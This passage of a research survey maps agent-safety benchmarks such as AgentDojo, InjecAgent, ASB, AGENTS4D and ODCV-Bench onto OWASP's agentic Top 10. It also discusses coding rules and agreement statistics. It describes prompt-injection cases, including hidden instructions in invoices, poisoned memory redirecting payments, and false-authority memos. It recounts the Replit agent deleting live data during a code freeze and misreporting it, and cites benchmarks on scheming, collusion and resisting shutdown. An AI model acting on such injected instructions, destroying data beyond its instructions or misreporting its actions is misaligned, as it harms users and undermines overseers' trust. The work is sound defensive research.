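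| ASI07 | Someone injects, forges, replays, intercepts or alters a message on its way between agents | Trigger |
| ASI08 | A fault spreads beyond its origin, across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet | Outcome |
| ASI09 | A person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful action | Outcome |
| ASI10 | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorized scope | Outcome |

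AIR's rule for ASI10 also takes in agents that an adversary operates, which goes beyond drift without an attacker.

The rules produced 964 codes for the 451 records within OWASP's scope, or 2.14 per record. Of these records, 101 have a single code, and the other 350 average about 2.5 each. AIR marks another 36 records as out of scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in machines that don't run on generative models.

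The average would probably be lower under stricter rules, so it partly reflects AIR's choices. Still, it shows that fitting several categories is normal when the rules allow it. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise against using the counts to judge how common or dangerous each category is.

### Separate labels for source, method and harm

A different solution is to stop asking one list to describe everything. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, present a benchmark of 328 attacks on agents that do office work with files, web pages and tools. Every case gets three separate labels:

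- The risk source is where the attack reaches the agent. The six options are the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, long-term memory and an MCP or other tool service.
- The induction strategy is how the attack tries to influence the agent. Its six options include a false claim of authority, an instruction hidden in a minor part of a document, and encoded text.
- The target harm is what the attack is meant to achieve. There are nine options, among them data leakage, destructive action and privilege escalation.

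The benchmark numbers its induction strategies T1 to T6, which have nothing to do with OWASP's T1 to T6.

Several of its cases start from the same ordinary task, in which the agent, acting as a logistics manager, has to combine four policy files into a staff manual. In one case, a memo among the files falsely claims the personnel department's authority and is meant to get invented staff data into the manual. This case is labelled uploaded file, false authority and data leakage. In another, a comment on a web page contains a request for details of the computer the agent runs on, and the labels are web page, hidden instruction and internal reconnaissance. Both cases would most naturally get ASI01 as their main code on OWASP's list, so a coverage matrix would show no difference between them.

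The source of an attack affects how often it succeeds. Zhou and colleagues ran every case on 20 combinations of language model and agent software. Among runs with some sign that the agent had met the attack, hidden instructions succeeded in 98.66 per cent when they arrived in an add-on skill and 46.53 per cent when they came through a tool service. Those two sets of cases also differ in other ways, so Zhou and colleagues compared 66 cases in groups that shared a task, a strategy and a harm but used different sources. Within a group, the success rate still varied by about 41 percentage points on average, a difference that a single code would hide.

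Two of the benchmark's labelling rules are useful for any mapping. The first is that the source is whatever directly carries the attack, regardless of who wrote it or where the damage occurs. If a benign tool opens a malicious file, the source is the file, and opening it does not make the tool part of a supply chain attack. The other rule is that a case gets a second harm label only if the scorer checks for a separate consequence using separate evidence. Steps leading to the main harm don't get their own labels.

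Zhou and colleagues also fix these labels before any agent runs the case. They record what happens in a run separately, under seven stages of the agent's work, such as planning and tool use. Nearly 98 per cent of unsafe runs left evidence at two or more stages, so labels based on runs would often give one case several labels, and these would change from model to model. Coverage is a property of the test, so a mapper should code the test as written.

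Separate labels can't replace OWASP's codes, though, because a company that has planned its defences around the Top 10 needs results in those terms. All 328 cases also involve an attacker, so the scheme has no label for failures without one. Ratings in *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark that also separates entry points from effects, suggest that splitting the labels doesn't remove every doubt either. Twenty volunteers with relevant experience rated the effects 4.18 out of 5 for distinctness and the entry points 3.91.

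### A coding procedure

The procedure below combines OWASP's boundary rules, AIR's evidence rules and AGENTS4D's separation of labels. None of the three contains the combined procedure.

1. Check that the case meets the three conditions for coverage: the mechanism, the access it needs and a suitable scorer.
2. Write one line each for the trigger, the mechanism and the outcome, and note which file, tool or scoring rule supports each line.
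3. Ask whether an attacker supplies anything. If nobody does, rule out ASI01, ASI04 and ASI07.
4. Apply OWASP's boundary rules and list every remaining code whose evidence the case contains.
5. Add ASI08 only if the fault spreads to other agents or workflows, and ASI09 only if a person takes the harmful action.
6. Choose a primary code by replacing each suspicious element with an ordinary one. The element whose replacement makes the failure disappear is the decisive one, and the code that describes it comes first.

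The last step borrows from two papers. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, gives each attack one class according to its decisive mechanism. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) rebuilds reported incidents offline and compares each with a control that lacks only the suspected cause. The replacement test is a thought experiment based on this comparison.

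Three cases show how the procedure works. The first two are invented, and the third is Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident.

| Case | Trigger | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bank transfer | An instruction hidden in an invoice | The agent follows it and uses its payment tool | Money goes to the attacker |
| False memory | A web page with a false account number | The agent stores the number and uses it days later | A supplier's payment goes to the attacker |
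| Deleted database | A test suite connected to live data | The agent runs the tests while fixing a bug | The live data is gone |

#### An injected bank transfer

A user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains an extra instruction to send 500 dollars to a second account. This case counts because the agent has a payment tool and the scorer checks whether any money reached the second account.

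An attacker wrote the extra line, so step 3 rules out no categories. The line directly redirects what the agent does, which is ASI01. The agent then uses a legitimate tool harmfully within its privileges, which meets AIR's evidence rule for ASI02. ASI03 doesn't apply because the agent gains no new privileges, ASI04 because its payment tool isn't malicious, ASI05 because it runs no injected code, and ASI06 because nothing stays in storage for later.

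The case has one agent and no human approver, which rules out ASI08 (cascading failures) and ASI09 (human-agent trust exploitation). Replacing the extra line in the invoice with ordinary invoice text removes the failure, so ASI01 (agent goal hijack) is the primary code. The payment tool is already ordinary, so ASI02 (tool misuse and exploitation) is secondary.

Small changes to the case would change which codes apply. If the agent had to use a password it found in another file, ASI03 would apply. If the instruction were in the description of a payment tool from a dishonest supplier, ASI04 would apply. If the agent asked the user to confirm the second payment and the user agreed because they trusted the agent, ASI09 would also apply.

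#### A false memory used in a later session

In the first session of a test case, an agent summarises a web page containing a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves the claim to long-term memory. In a second session some days later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent sends the money to the saved account. The scorer checks where the payment went. The case counts as memory poisoning because the agent's memory carries over into the second session.

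The false account number is stored context that affects a later action, so ASI06 applies. ASI02 also applies on AIR's wording, because the agent again misuses a legitimate payment tool it has permission to use. ASI01 is more debatable. AIR's rule includes content that redirects an agent's decisions, as the false number does. But in the second session the agent is still trying to do what the user asked, and the attacker influences it only through stored context. OWASP's distinction between direct redirection and lasting corruption therefore supports leaving ASI01 out.

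AIR's rule for ASI08 mentions faults that spread across sessions, so a literal reading would apply it to every test of long-term memory. Sotiropoulos's slides use a narrower definition, which requires the fault to spread across linked agents. One agent making one wrong payment doesn't meet that definition, so the procedure leaves ASI08 out.

Replacing the false number with the correct one removes the failure, so ASI06 is primary. However, Truong-Le and colleagues put an attack in their memory class only if it cannot work without poisoning the memory, and not if the memory merely delivers an instruction. For example, if a benchmark loads a memory that already contains the words "send all invoices to this address" and the agent obeys at once, they would classify the attack as prompt injection, because the same sentence in an email would have worked just as well.

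#### A database deleted with no attacker

The Replit deletion happened in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. To test the reported cause, Wang and colleagues gave agents a bug to fix in a small application under a code freeze. The application's test suite used the live database, and running the tests wiped its data. In the control, the tests used a temporary database. The agents wiped the live data in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 control sessions. A program checked the database afterwards, so the scoring didn't depend on the agent's account.

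Step 3 rules out ASI01, ASI04 and ASI07 because there is no attacker. The agent had access to the database and used an ordinary tool, the test command, in an unsafe way. That meets AIR's rule for ASI02, which doesn't mention an attacker. ASI05 is doubtful because running tests is a normal part of fixing a bug, so nothing ran that should have been blocked. Only one agent is involved, and no human approves the step.

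Whether a case belongs in ASI10 depends on what "authorized" means. Replit's agent had the technical privileges to delete data, but its user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. The deletion suggests ASI02 if "authorized" means allowed by the agent's privileges, and ASI10 if it means allowed by the user. The agent also misreported what it had done, which strengthens the case for ASI10 in the original incident. The agents in the reconstruction were carrying out their assigned task and missed a hazard, so ASI02 fits them better.

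OWASP's material doesn't settle which category covers an agent deleting production data. Sotiropoulos and the launch post use the Replit incident to illustrate ASI10, while the Top 10 document puts an example of an agent deleting production data under ASI05.

Under the replacement test, swapping the shared database for a temporary one removes the harm, so the decisive element is a mistake in how people set up the system. None of the ten codes describes that kind of mistake. ASI02 becomes the primary code only because it describes the agent's part in the failure. Its pairing with T2 on the older list doesn't apply here because T2 requires an attacker. The nearest match on that list is part of T7.

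### One label or several

The procedure produces a primary code and a fuller list, and the two give different pictures of the same three cases.

| Case | Primary code only | Every code the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Injected bank transfer | ASI01 | ASI01, ASI02 |
| False memory | ASI06 | ASI06, ASI02 |
| Deleted database | ASI02 | ASI02 |

The share of this tiny benchmark that tests tool misuse (ASI02) rises from a third with one label per case to all of it with several. Breadth is three categories out of ten either way, but the effective number of categories falls from 3 to about 2.6, because ASI02 accounts for three of the five labels. The difference between the two labeling methods could be larger in a bigger benchmark, since almost any attack on an agent ends in a harmful tool call. A category can therefore look well covered when it appears only as the last step of tests designed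 for something else.

If each case gets a single label, the shares add up to 100 per cent and nobody can inflate coverage by giving each case more codes. Single labels also require a tie-breaking rule, and reasonable rules differ. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision. Truong-Le and colleagues choose the decisive mechanism. A malicious instruction inside a tampered add-on would therefore be classified by the instruction the agent read under the first rule, but as a supply-chain case under the second if the attack could not have worked without the add-on.

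Even with a fixed rule for assigning cases, the ranking of categories depends on what you count. Truong-Le and colleagues sorted 284 distinct attacks into eight classes. Attacks on tools and MCP formed the largest class, but prompt injection appeared in the most papers.

Giving a test case several labels preserves more information, which matters most when the cases are messy. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 GitHub reports of problems with coding agents and allowed several labels for each, because many reports involved more than one kind of failure. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) combined single and multiple labels for 100 security advisories. Its annotators first identified the main way each system was exposed, then assigned one or more categories from OWASP's list for language model applications.

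AIR also stores a dominant code first in each record. This code could serve as a single label, but a ranking by first code would mix human judgement with automatic ordering. In 271 records, the curator had already chosen at least one code, and those choices stay first. In another 175, rules assigned all the codes, and five records have overrides.

For reporting coverage, it is safest to publish both the primary and secondary codes. A category that appears only as a secondary code has some coverage, but no test in the benchmark was designed mainly around it. Zhou and colleagues' rule for second labels is a stricter compromise. Applied to OWASP's codes, it would drop ASI02 from the bank transfer, because the scorer has no evidence for it beyond the transfer itself.

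### Whether two people would agree

A procedure is only useful if different people get similar results with it. AIR can't show this for its codes because its second reviewer could see the first labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic. Their rules are documented and a program can reapply them, but it will also reproduce any mistakes in the rules.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. In this invented example, two coders independently sort 100 test cases into ASI01 and ASI06:

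| | Coder B chose ASI01 | Coder B chose ASI06 |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A chose ASI01 | 55 | 15 |
| Coder A chose ASI06 | 5 | 25 |

They agree on 55 + 25 = 80 cases, so observed agreement is 0.80. Coder A chose ASI01 for 70 cases and Coder B for 60. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, both would have picked ASI01 in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of cases and ASI06 in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, for a chance agreement of 0.54. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

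kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) explains that the result needs an uncertainty interval. The analysis compared experts' ranking of risks for language model applications with a ranking based on incidents. The weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. That interval includes 0, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

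Kappa can also mislead when one category dominates, as it does in many agent benchmarks. Suppose the two coders label 100 cases. Both choose ASI01 for 90, and they disagree on the other ten, with each coder choosing ASI06 for five. They agree 90 per cent of the time, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, is about 0.89 for the same labels. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* reports both measures, with a kappa of 0.76 and an AC1 of 0.95. Readers also need the raw counts, because neither measure shows which categories the coders confused.

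When each case can have several codes, a mapper can calculate kappa separately for each code or use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of labels either of them used. If one coder gives the bank transfer ASI01 and ASI02 and the other gives it only ASI01, the index is 0.5. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classified the responses to AI incidents, found an overall index of 0.66 between two human annotators. A language model scored 0.76 and 0.81 against the same two people. This makes a model a plausible extra coder, although its agreement with the annotators is less impressive because they often disagreed with each other.

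Wang and colleagues relied on models even more. Two models from different companies labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. Kappas ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. One author checked 30 incidents and agreed with the labels on all of them, but relabelling without sight of the first labels gave kappas of only 0.68 and 0.70. Perfect agreement on a small check is weak evidence, which is another reason to test AIR's codes blind.

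In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), for example, two researchers labelled 303 paid tasks from a marketplace where AI agents hire people, without seeing each other's labels in the first round. Their agreement in that round, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on whether a task was relevant to security and 0.81 on the class of threat. They then discussed their disagreements, and if they still couldn't agree on whether a task was relevant, they marked it as not relevant.

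For a coverage matrix, two people would each apply the written procedure to the same sample of test cases and record their codes before comparing them. A table of their disagreements would show which categories are hard to tell apart. If most of the disagreements were between ASI02 and ASI10, for example, the coders would need to decide whether "authorized" refers to technical privileges or to the user's instructions. They could then rewrite the rule and test it on new cases, since agreement on the old ones might only reflect their discussion.

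## What forty benchmarks cover when their risks are translated into OWASP's categories

No published study appears to map the whole field of agent safety benchmarks onto OWASP's lists. The closest substitute is *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 40 benchmarks into ten risk categories of its own. (This is not the Li who led the ADR study at Uber.) Translating those categories into ASI codes gives a rough picture of which OWASP threats the field's benchmarks test.

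### Forty benchmarks and ten risks

Li and colleagues searched academic databases between January and March 2026 and followed citations from three well-known benchmarks, ToolEmu, AgentHarm and InjecAgent. A benchmark qualified if it evaluated agents that use tools, run code or act in an environment, explicitly measured safety, security or alignment, and came with enough data, code or detail for others to repeat the test. Forty benchmarks qualified, 17 of them peer-reviewed. They left five related works out of the counts, including R-Judge, in which a model has to spot risks in a record of an agent's actions but does not act itself.

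A benchmark got a primary mark for a risk if testing that risk was one of its stated aims, and a secondary mark if only some of its test cases touched on it. Nine benchmarks have two primary marks and the other 31 have one, for a total of 49.

The marks rest mostly on one person's judgement. The first author assigned them after reading each paper, and three language models then checked the finished matrix for mistakes, leaving 446 of its 450 cells unchanged. The models were reviewing existing answers, not coding the benchmarks independently, so there is no kappa to report and, as Li and colleagues point out, the small number of changes is weak evidence of reliability.

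A primary mark also requires less than coverage as defined so far. It shows what a benchmark's builders set out to test, and nobody checked case by case whether the tests meet the three conditions for coverage.

The search ended in March 2026, so the corpus is already dated. It doesn't include ADR-Bench, AGENTS4D or *AgentThreatBench*, a test suite built directly from OWASP's agentic threats. That suite is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. AgentThreatBench scores task completion and resistance to attack separately, which many larger benchmarks don't do, but its data-leak test has only eight samples, some of which contain no attack.

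### From ten risks to ten codes

The table shows how many benchmarks have a primary mark for each risk. The last column is an interpretation based on the two sets of definitions and does not come from Li and colleagues or OWASP.

| Risk category | What it includes | Primary marks | Closest ASI codes (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The agent carries out a user's harmful request | 4 | None, or ASI10 on a broad reading |
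| Injection | Instructions hidden in outside data redirect the agent | 5 | ASI01; sometimes ASI04 or ASI07 |
| Tool misuse | The agent carries out a reasonable plan in a damaging way | 5 | ASI02; sometimes ASI05 |
| Misalignment | The agent meets its target by breaking implicit rules | 4 | ASI10 in part |
| Multi-agent | Agents collude, leak information or spread errors | 9 | ASI07, ASI08 or ASI10 |
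| Memory | Attackers poison stored context, or the agent loses or confuses it | 7 | ASI06 |
| Environment | The agent harms its surroundings, or loads a tampered tool | 3 | ASI04 for tampered tools, otherwise none |
| Autonomy | The agent evades oversight, copies itself or resists shutdown | 6 | ASI10 |
| Privacy | The agent exposes sensitive data or sends it out | 6 | None of its own; ASI01, ASI02 or ASI03 depending on the cause |
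| Robustness | The agent acts on hallucinations or behaves inconsistently | 0 | ASI08 in part |

Memory comes closest to a one-to-one match. Most of the other categories split between codes, and a few have no good equivalent.

The privacy category has no equivalent in OWASP's agentic Top 10 because it describes an outcome, leaked data, while OWASP's codes cover only the ways a leak can happen. All six privacy benchmarks have a second primary mark, for injection, tool misuse or multi-agent risks, so someone mapping the benchmarks to OWASP can drop the privacy category without losing any of them.

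The environment category's definition mentions attackers who plant malicious plug-ins or MCP servers, which fall under OWASP's supply chain category (ASI04). But the three benchmarks with a primary mark in the environment category all put a simulated robot in a household and check whether it does something physically dangerous. Translating the category by its definition would therefore wrongly count all three as tests of ASI04.

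The nine multi-agent benchmarks make up the largest category, but not all of them test insecure communication (ASI07). At least three study collusion, where the messages may be genuine and the danger lies in what the agents agree to do, so ASI10 fits them better. Li and colleagues also found no benchmark that tests cascading failures between agents (ASI08). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that benchmarks concentrate on user queries and tool responses, while communication between agents is "largely understudied". The difference between the two surveys is partly explained by what Li and colleagues counted, which was benchmarks that involve several agents, whether or not they test the channel between them.

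The count for Rogue Agents (ASI10) depends on how broadly one reads that code. The six autonomy benchmarks fit it well. Adding the misalignment benchmarks, in which an agent breaks rules to hit a target, brings the total to ten. The broader rule in *The Agent Incident Registry* also includes the misuse benchmarks, which brings the total to 13. SafePro is marked for both misuse and misalignment but counts once. ASI10 could therefore be one of the better-tested codes in the Top 10 or comfortably the best-tested.

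Three OWASP codes have no matching category: Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09). Some benchmarks may still test for them. For example, MCP-SafetyBench includes identity spoofing among its attacks, and RAS-Eval classifies its cases by a standard list of software weaknesses. The ten category counts can't show whether a benchmark tests for these threats, which is a reason to look at its test cases.

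Li and colleagues also sort the benchmarks by the five sources of pressure described earlier. Thirteen rely on poisoned data, nine on other agents, eight on the task's incentives, six on the agent's own tendencies and four on a harmful user. Most of OWASP's categories describe an outsider attacking the agent, but at least 18 of the forty benchmarks don't depend mainly on such an attack.

### Narrow methods behind the counts

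The forty benchmarks look broad and well balanced on their own list of risks. Nine of the ten categories have at least one primary mark, and the effective number of categories is about 8.6. These figures don't measure how the benchmarks test each risk, and Li and colleagues found much less variety in the testing methods.

Thirty-four of the forty benchmarks run in sandboxes, isolated environments whose tools are often simplified or synthetic. Four use containers with real software, one uses live websites, and one uses a language model to generate the tools' replies. A sandbox can leave out the clutter, odd permissions and half-broken systems that agents encounter in real use. Li and colleagues argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. They cite OpenAgentSafety, a container benchmark in which agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 per cent of vulnerable tasks, and ToolEmu, where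 the figure was 23.9 per cent. The claim is plausible, but this comparison is weak support for it because the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent tested in a 2023 study, and the two benchmarks use different tasks and models.

Twenty-six benchmarks also limit the agent to a fixed set of tools, so it can't do damage that requires any other tool. In one scheming benchmark from the corpus, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59 to 3 per cent. Someone who ran only the version without that tool would have concluded that the agent hardly schemes.

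Finally, 24 benchmarks measure safety without measuring usefulness. This rewards agents that refuse everything and agents that are too weak to carry out an attack. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. Judged only on attack success, the weakest models would have ranked among the safest.

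According to the codings that Li and colleagues published for each benchmark, 15 of the forty have all three limitations, and only two have none: ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to hit a performance target, and OpenAgentSafety. Neither was built around injection, memory or messages between agents. Li and Fung also created ODCV-Bench, so their coding of it calls for some caution, although the features they coded are easy to check.

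### Whether a good score carries over

To infer that an agent is safe because it does well on benchmarks covering many categories, we have to assume that results on some tests predict behaviour on others. Li and colleagues looked for a sign of this by running twelve models on four benchmarks and comparing the models' rankings.

They used 50 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, 50 cases from each of AgentDojo's five workspaces and 50 cases from InjecAgent. For ODCV-Bench, they used existing scores on 40 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt. The table shows the paper's reported results for seven of the twelve models. Each number is a rate of unsafe behaviour, so higher means less safe.

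| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

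The rankings seem to contradict one another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the safest models on AgentHarm but fail every time on AgentDojo, while Grok 4.20 is the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

#### Kendall's W

To put a number on the disagreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. Each benchmark ranks the models, and each model's ranks are then added up. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low sums and others very high ones. If they don't, the sums bunch together. The formula is

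W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared distances between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. Suppose four benchmarks all put three models in the same order. The rank sums are 4, 8 and 12, the average is 8, and S is 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. W is then 12 × 32 ÷ (16 × 24) = 1, which is perfect agreement. If the orders cancelled out and every model's ranks summed to 8, W would be 0.

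For the eleven models with results on all four benchmarks, the published W is 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. If the four rankings were unrelated, W would be at least 0.10 94 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can produce contradictory verdicts on safety.

But 0.10 is lower than even the average W for unrelated rankings, which is 1 ÷ m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. A value below that average can easily occur by chance, but it can also mean that one ranking runs opposite to the others.

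#### A column that looks reversed

AgentDojo's column seems the most likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. But in the original benchmark, Debenedetti and colleagues define the security check as a test of whether the attacker's goal was met, so one minus the score is the share of attacks that failed. *SPA* (2026), a study of defences for agents that keep information between queries, interprets the check the same way.

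The mistake would be easy to make. The study's scripts suggest that the team ran AgentDojo in Inspect, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* documentation is ambiguous. It defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite.

Other results also point to a reversal. *RATION* (2026), a study of access control for agents, reports that attacks on an undefended GPT-5.4 succeed in 0.2 per cent of AgentDojo cases, compared with 100 per cent in the table above. Inspect Evals reports 8.5 per cent for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table also oddly shows three leading models following every injected instruction in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent.

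Li and colleagues argue that the perfect scores reflect real vulnerability, because the most capable models follow all instructions, and note that the model rankings are similar across AgentDojo's workspaces. But the rankings would be just as similar if the whole column were reversed. A reversed column is the most likely explanation for now, and the released scripts and result files should show whether it is correct.

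Reversing AgentDojo's column raises W from about 0.19, for the table as printed, to about 0.56 (p is about 0.01), which suggests moderate agreement between the benchmarks. Both values are recalculated from the rounded scores in the paper, with the standard correction for ties. With the column reversed, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do well on all four benchmarks, and Grok 4.20 comes last on each.

This corrected figure isn't strong evidence of agreement either, because it depends heavily on Grok. The other ten models all score zero on InjecAgent, so without Grok that benchmark can't rank them. Across the remaining three benchmarks, W for those ten models is about 0.48 (p ≈ 0.17). The data could reflect a modest general tendency for some models to be safer than others, or one unusually unsafe model with little difference among the rest.

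A few disagreements don't depend on AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on AgentHarm but has the second-highest violation rate on ODCV-Bench. Llama 4 Maverick is by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent but has the second-lowest violation rate on ODCV-Bench. These results are compatible because refusing a criminal's request, ignoring a hidden instruction and resisting pressure from a performance target are different abilities.

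#### What four benchmarks can establish

The four benchmarks cover three of the study's ten risks, and none was built to test memory, privileges or messages between agents. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent share a main risk, so only they could show whether two tests of the same threat agree, but InjecAgent separates just two of the twelve models from the rest. A model that fails none of 50 cases could still have a true failure rate of up to 7 per cent. GPT-5.4 tied for the best score on AgentHarm, for which it also served as the judge.

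It is more useful to compare benchmarks that test the same threat. *RATION* includes attack success rates for two models, without defenses, on four benchmarks of indirect prompt injection. One of the four is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test environment that covers many kinds of office and professional work.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.2% |
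| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| DTap, travel tasks | 50.8% | 53.3% |

All four benchmarks would get a mark under ASI01 in a coverage matrix. Results from AgentDojo and AgentDyn suggest that GPT-5.4 has practically solved the problem, while results from the other two suggest that it is about as vulnerable as its predecessor. AgentDojo and AgentDyn both used a message that claims to contain important instructions, and the other two used different kinds of attack. The newer model may have learned to recognise the "important instructions" attack, which has been public since 2024, without becoming much harder to hijack in general.

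An attack's success also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, most of them newer than those above, on AgentDojo. Attacks with the benchmark's standard fixed goals succeeded in at most 2.2 per cent of single attempts. Attacks that stayed close to the user's task but aimed for a wrong result succeeded in 3.4 to 16.4 per cent. In a separate set of language tasks, Claude Opus 5 was the most resistant to attacks with a harmful goal, which succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time, but attacks that aimed for an incorrect answer succeeded against it 19.2 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate for those attacks, at 9.6 per cent.

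Rankings can even reverse within a single benchmark. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models played both attacker and defender over several turns. When the defender had to protect a secret, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. When the attacker claimed a false authority, Claude failed in none, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Gemini in 26. Averaging the two scenarios would hide Claude's weakness at protecting secrets, which matters to a company whose agent handles passwords. Claude did far better than GPT-5.4, however, on *DTap*'s legal tasks, where indirect attacks succeeded against Claude in 9.5 to 12.5 per cent of cases and against GPT-5.4 in 58 to 59 per cent.

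The evidence that benchmark choice affects safety rankings is fairly strong, but it comes more from these comparisons than from Kendall's W. This matters for Li and colleagues' proposal that the field settle on a common set of eight to ten benchmarks covering all the risk categories. A common set would make results easier to compare, but it would leave room for only about one benchmark per category. For injection, the choice of that benchmark could determine whether GPT-5.4 looks nearly immune or highly vulnerable.

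A coverage table is more reliable for finding missing tests than for certifying an agent. For example, nine benchmarks involve several agents, but all nine use sandboxes with limited tools, and Li and colleagues found none that tests cascading failures, so a company that runs a network of agents would have to build that test itself. For a threat that has several benchmarks, the company can use the table to pick two or three with different attacks and environments, and run them on its own agent with the tools and permissions it uses in deployment.

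## Goal hijack, tool misuse and unexpected code execution

Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) and Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) are the easiest of the Top 10 threats to test. A researcher needs one agent, one session, an instruction planted in something the agent reads, and a way to check whether money moved, an email went out or a command ran. Tests of memory, messages between agents or misplaced human trust need a more complex set-up. Code execution is a little harder to test than the other two because commands need a computer to run on, and most early benchmarks only simulated one. Defences also concentrate on these threats; Shahriar and colleagues found that most target injection attacks.

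### Three suites of planted instructions

A security case in AgentDojo joins a user task to an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote both for four simulated applications and filled these with invented emails, messages and transactions. The planted text sits where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. Within each application, every user task meets every injection task, which is how 97 user tasks become 629 cases:

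| Application | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The suite therefore has 27 attacker goals, and the total number of combinations is a poor measure of how varied the attacks are. The suite has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

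In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the planted text contains an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Two fixed programs then check the result, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. AgentDojo also runs the injection tasks as ordinary user requests to check that an agent can carry them out. This guards against impossible attacks, which the InjecAgent team had to repair by hand.

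InjecAgent tests agents without a working application. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the "reviews" is a request to book an appointment. For 30 of the 62 attacker instructions, InjecAgent counts the attack as successful if the agent's next step is to call the harmful tool. The other 32 aim to steal data, which takes two steps. The agent has to call a tool to fetch the data, for which GPT-4 generates a plausible response, and then send that data to the attacker. InjecAgent excludes garbled outputs from its main success rate because an agent that produces nonsense has neither resisted the attack nor fallen for it.

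*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the third suite, covers more routes into the agent but checks less of what happens next. It has ten agents, including a system administrator and an online shop manager, with 50 tasks between them. It also has 400 attack tools, each with a matching goal such as deleting a customer database. An attack adds one of these tools to the agent's toolkit and plants an instruction to use it in the user's prompt, a tool's reply or the agent's standing instructions. Further cases attack through the agent's memory. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool, whether or not this would really have deleted any data.

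### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The original results for all three suites are now out of date, so the table compares them with results for newer models. The newer results come from *RATION* for AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and from Li and colleagues' twelve-model comparison for InjecAgent. Every figure is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Suite | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o: 47.7% | GPT-5.4: 0.2% |
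| InjecAgent | GPT-4: 23.6%, or 47.0% with a stronger opening line | 0% for ten of twelve models, on 50 cases |
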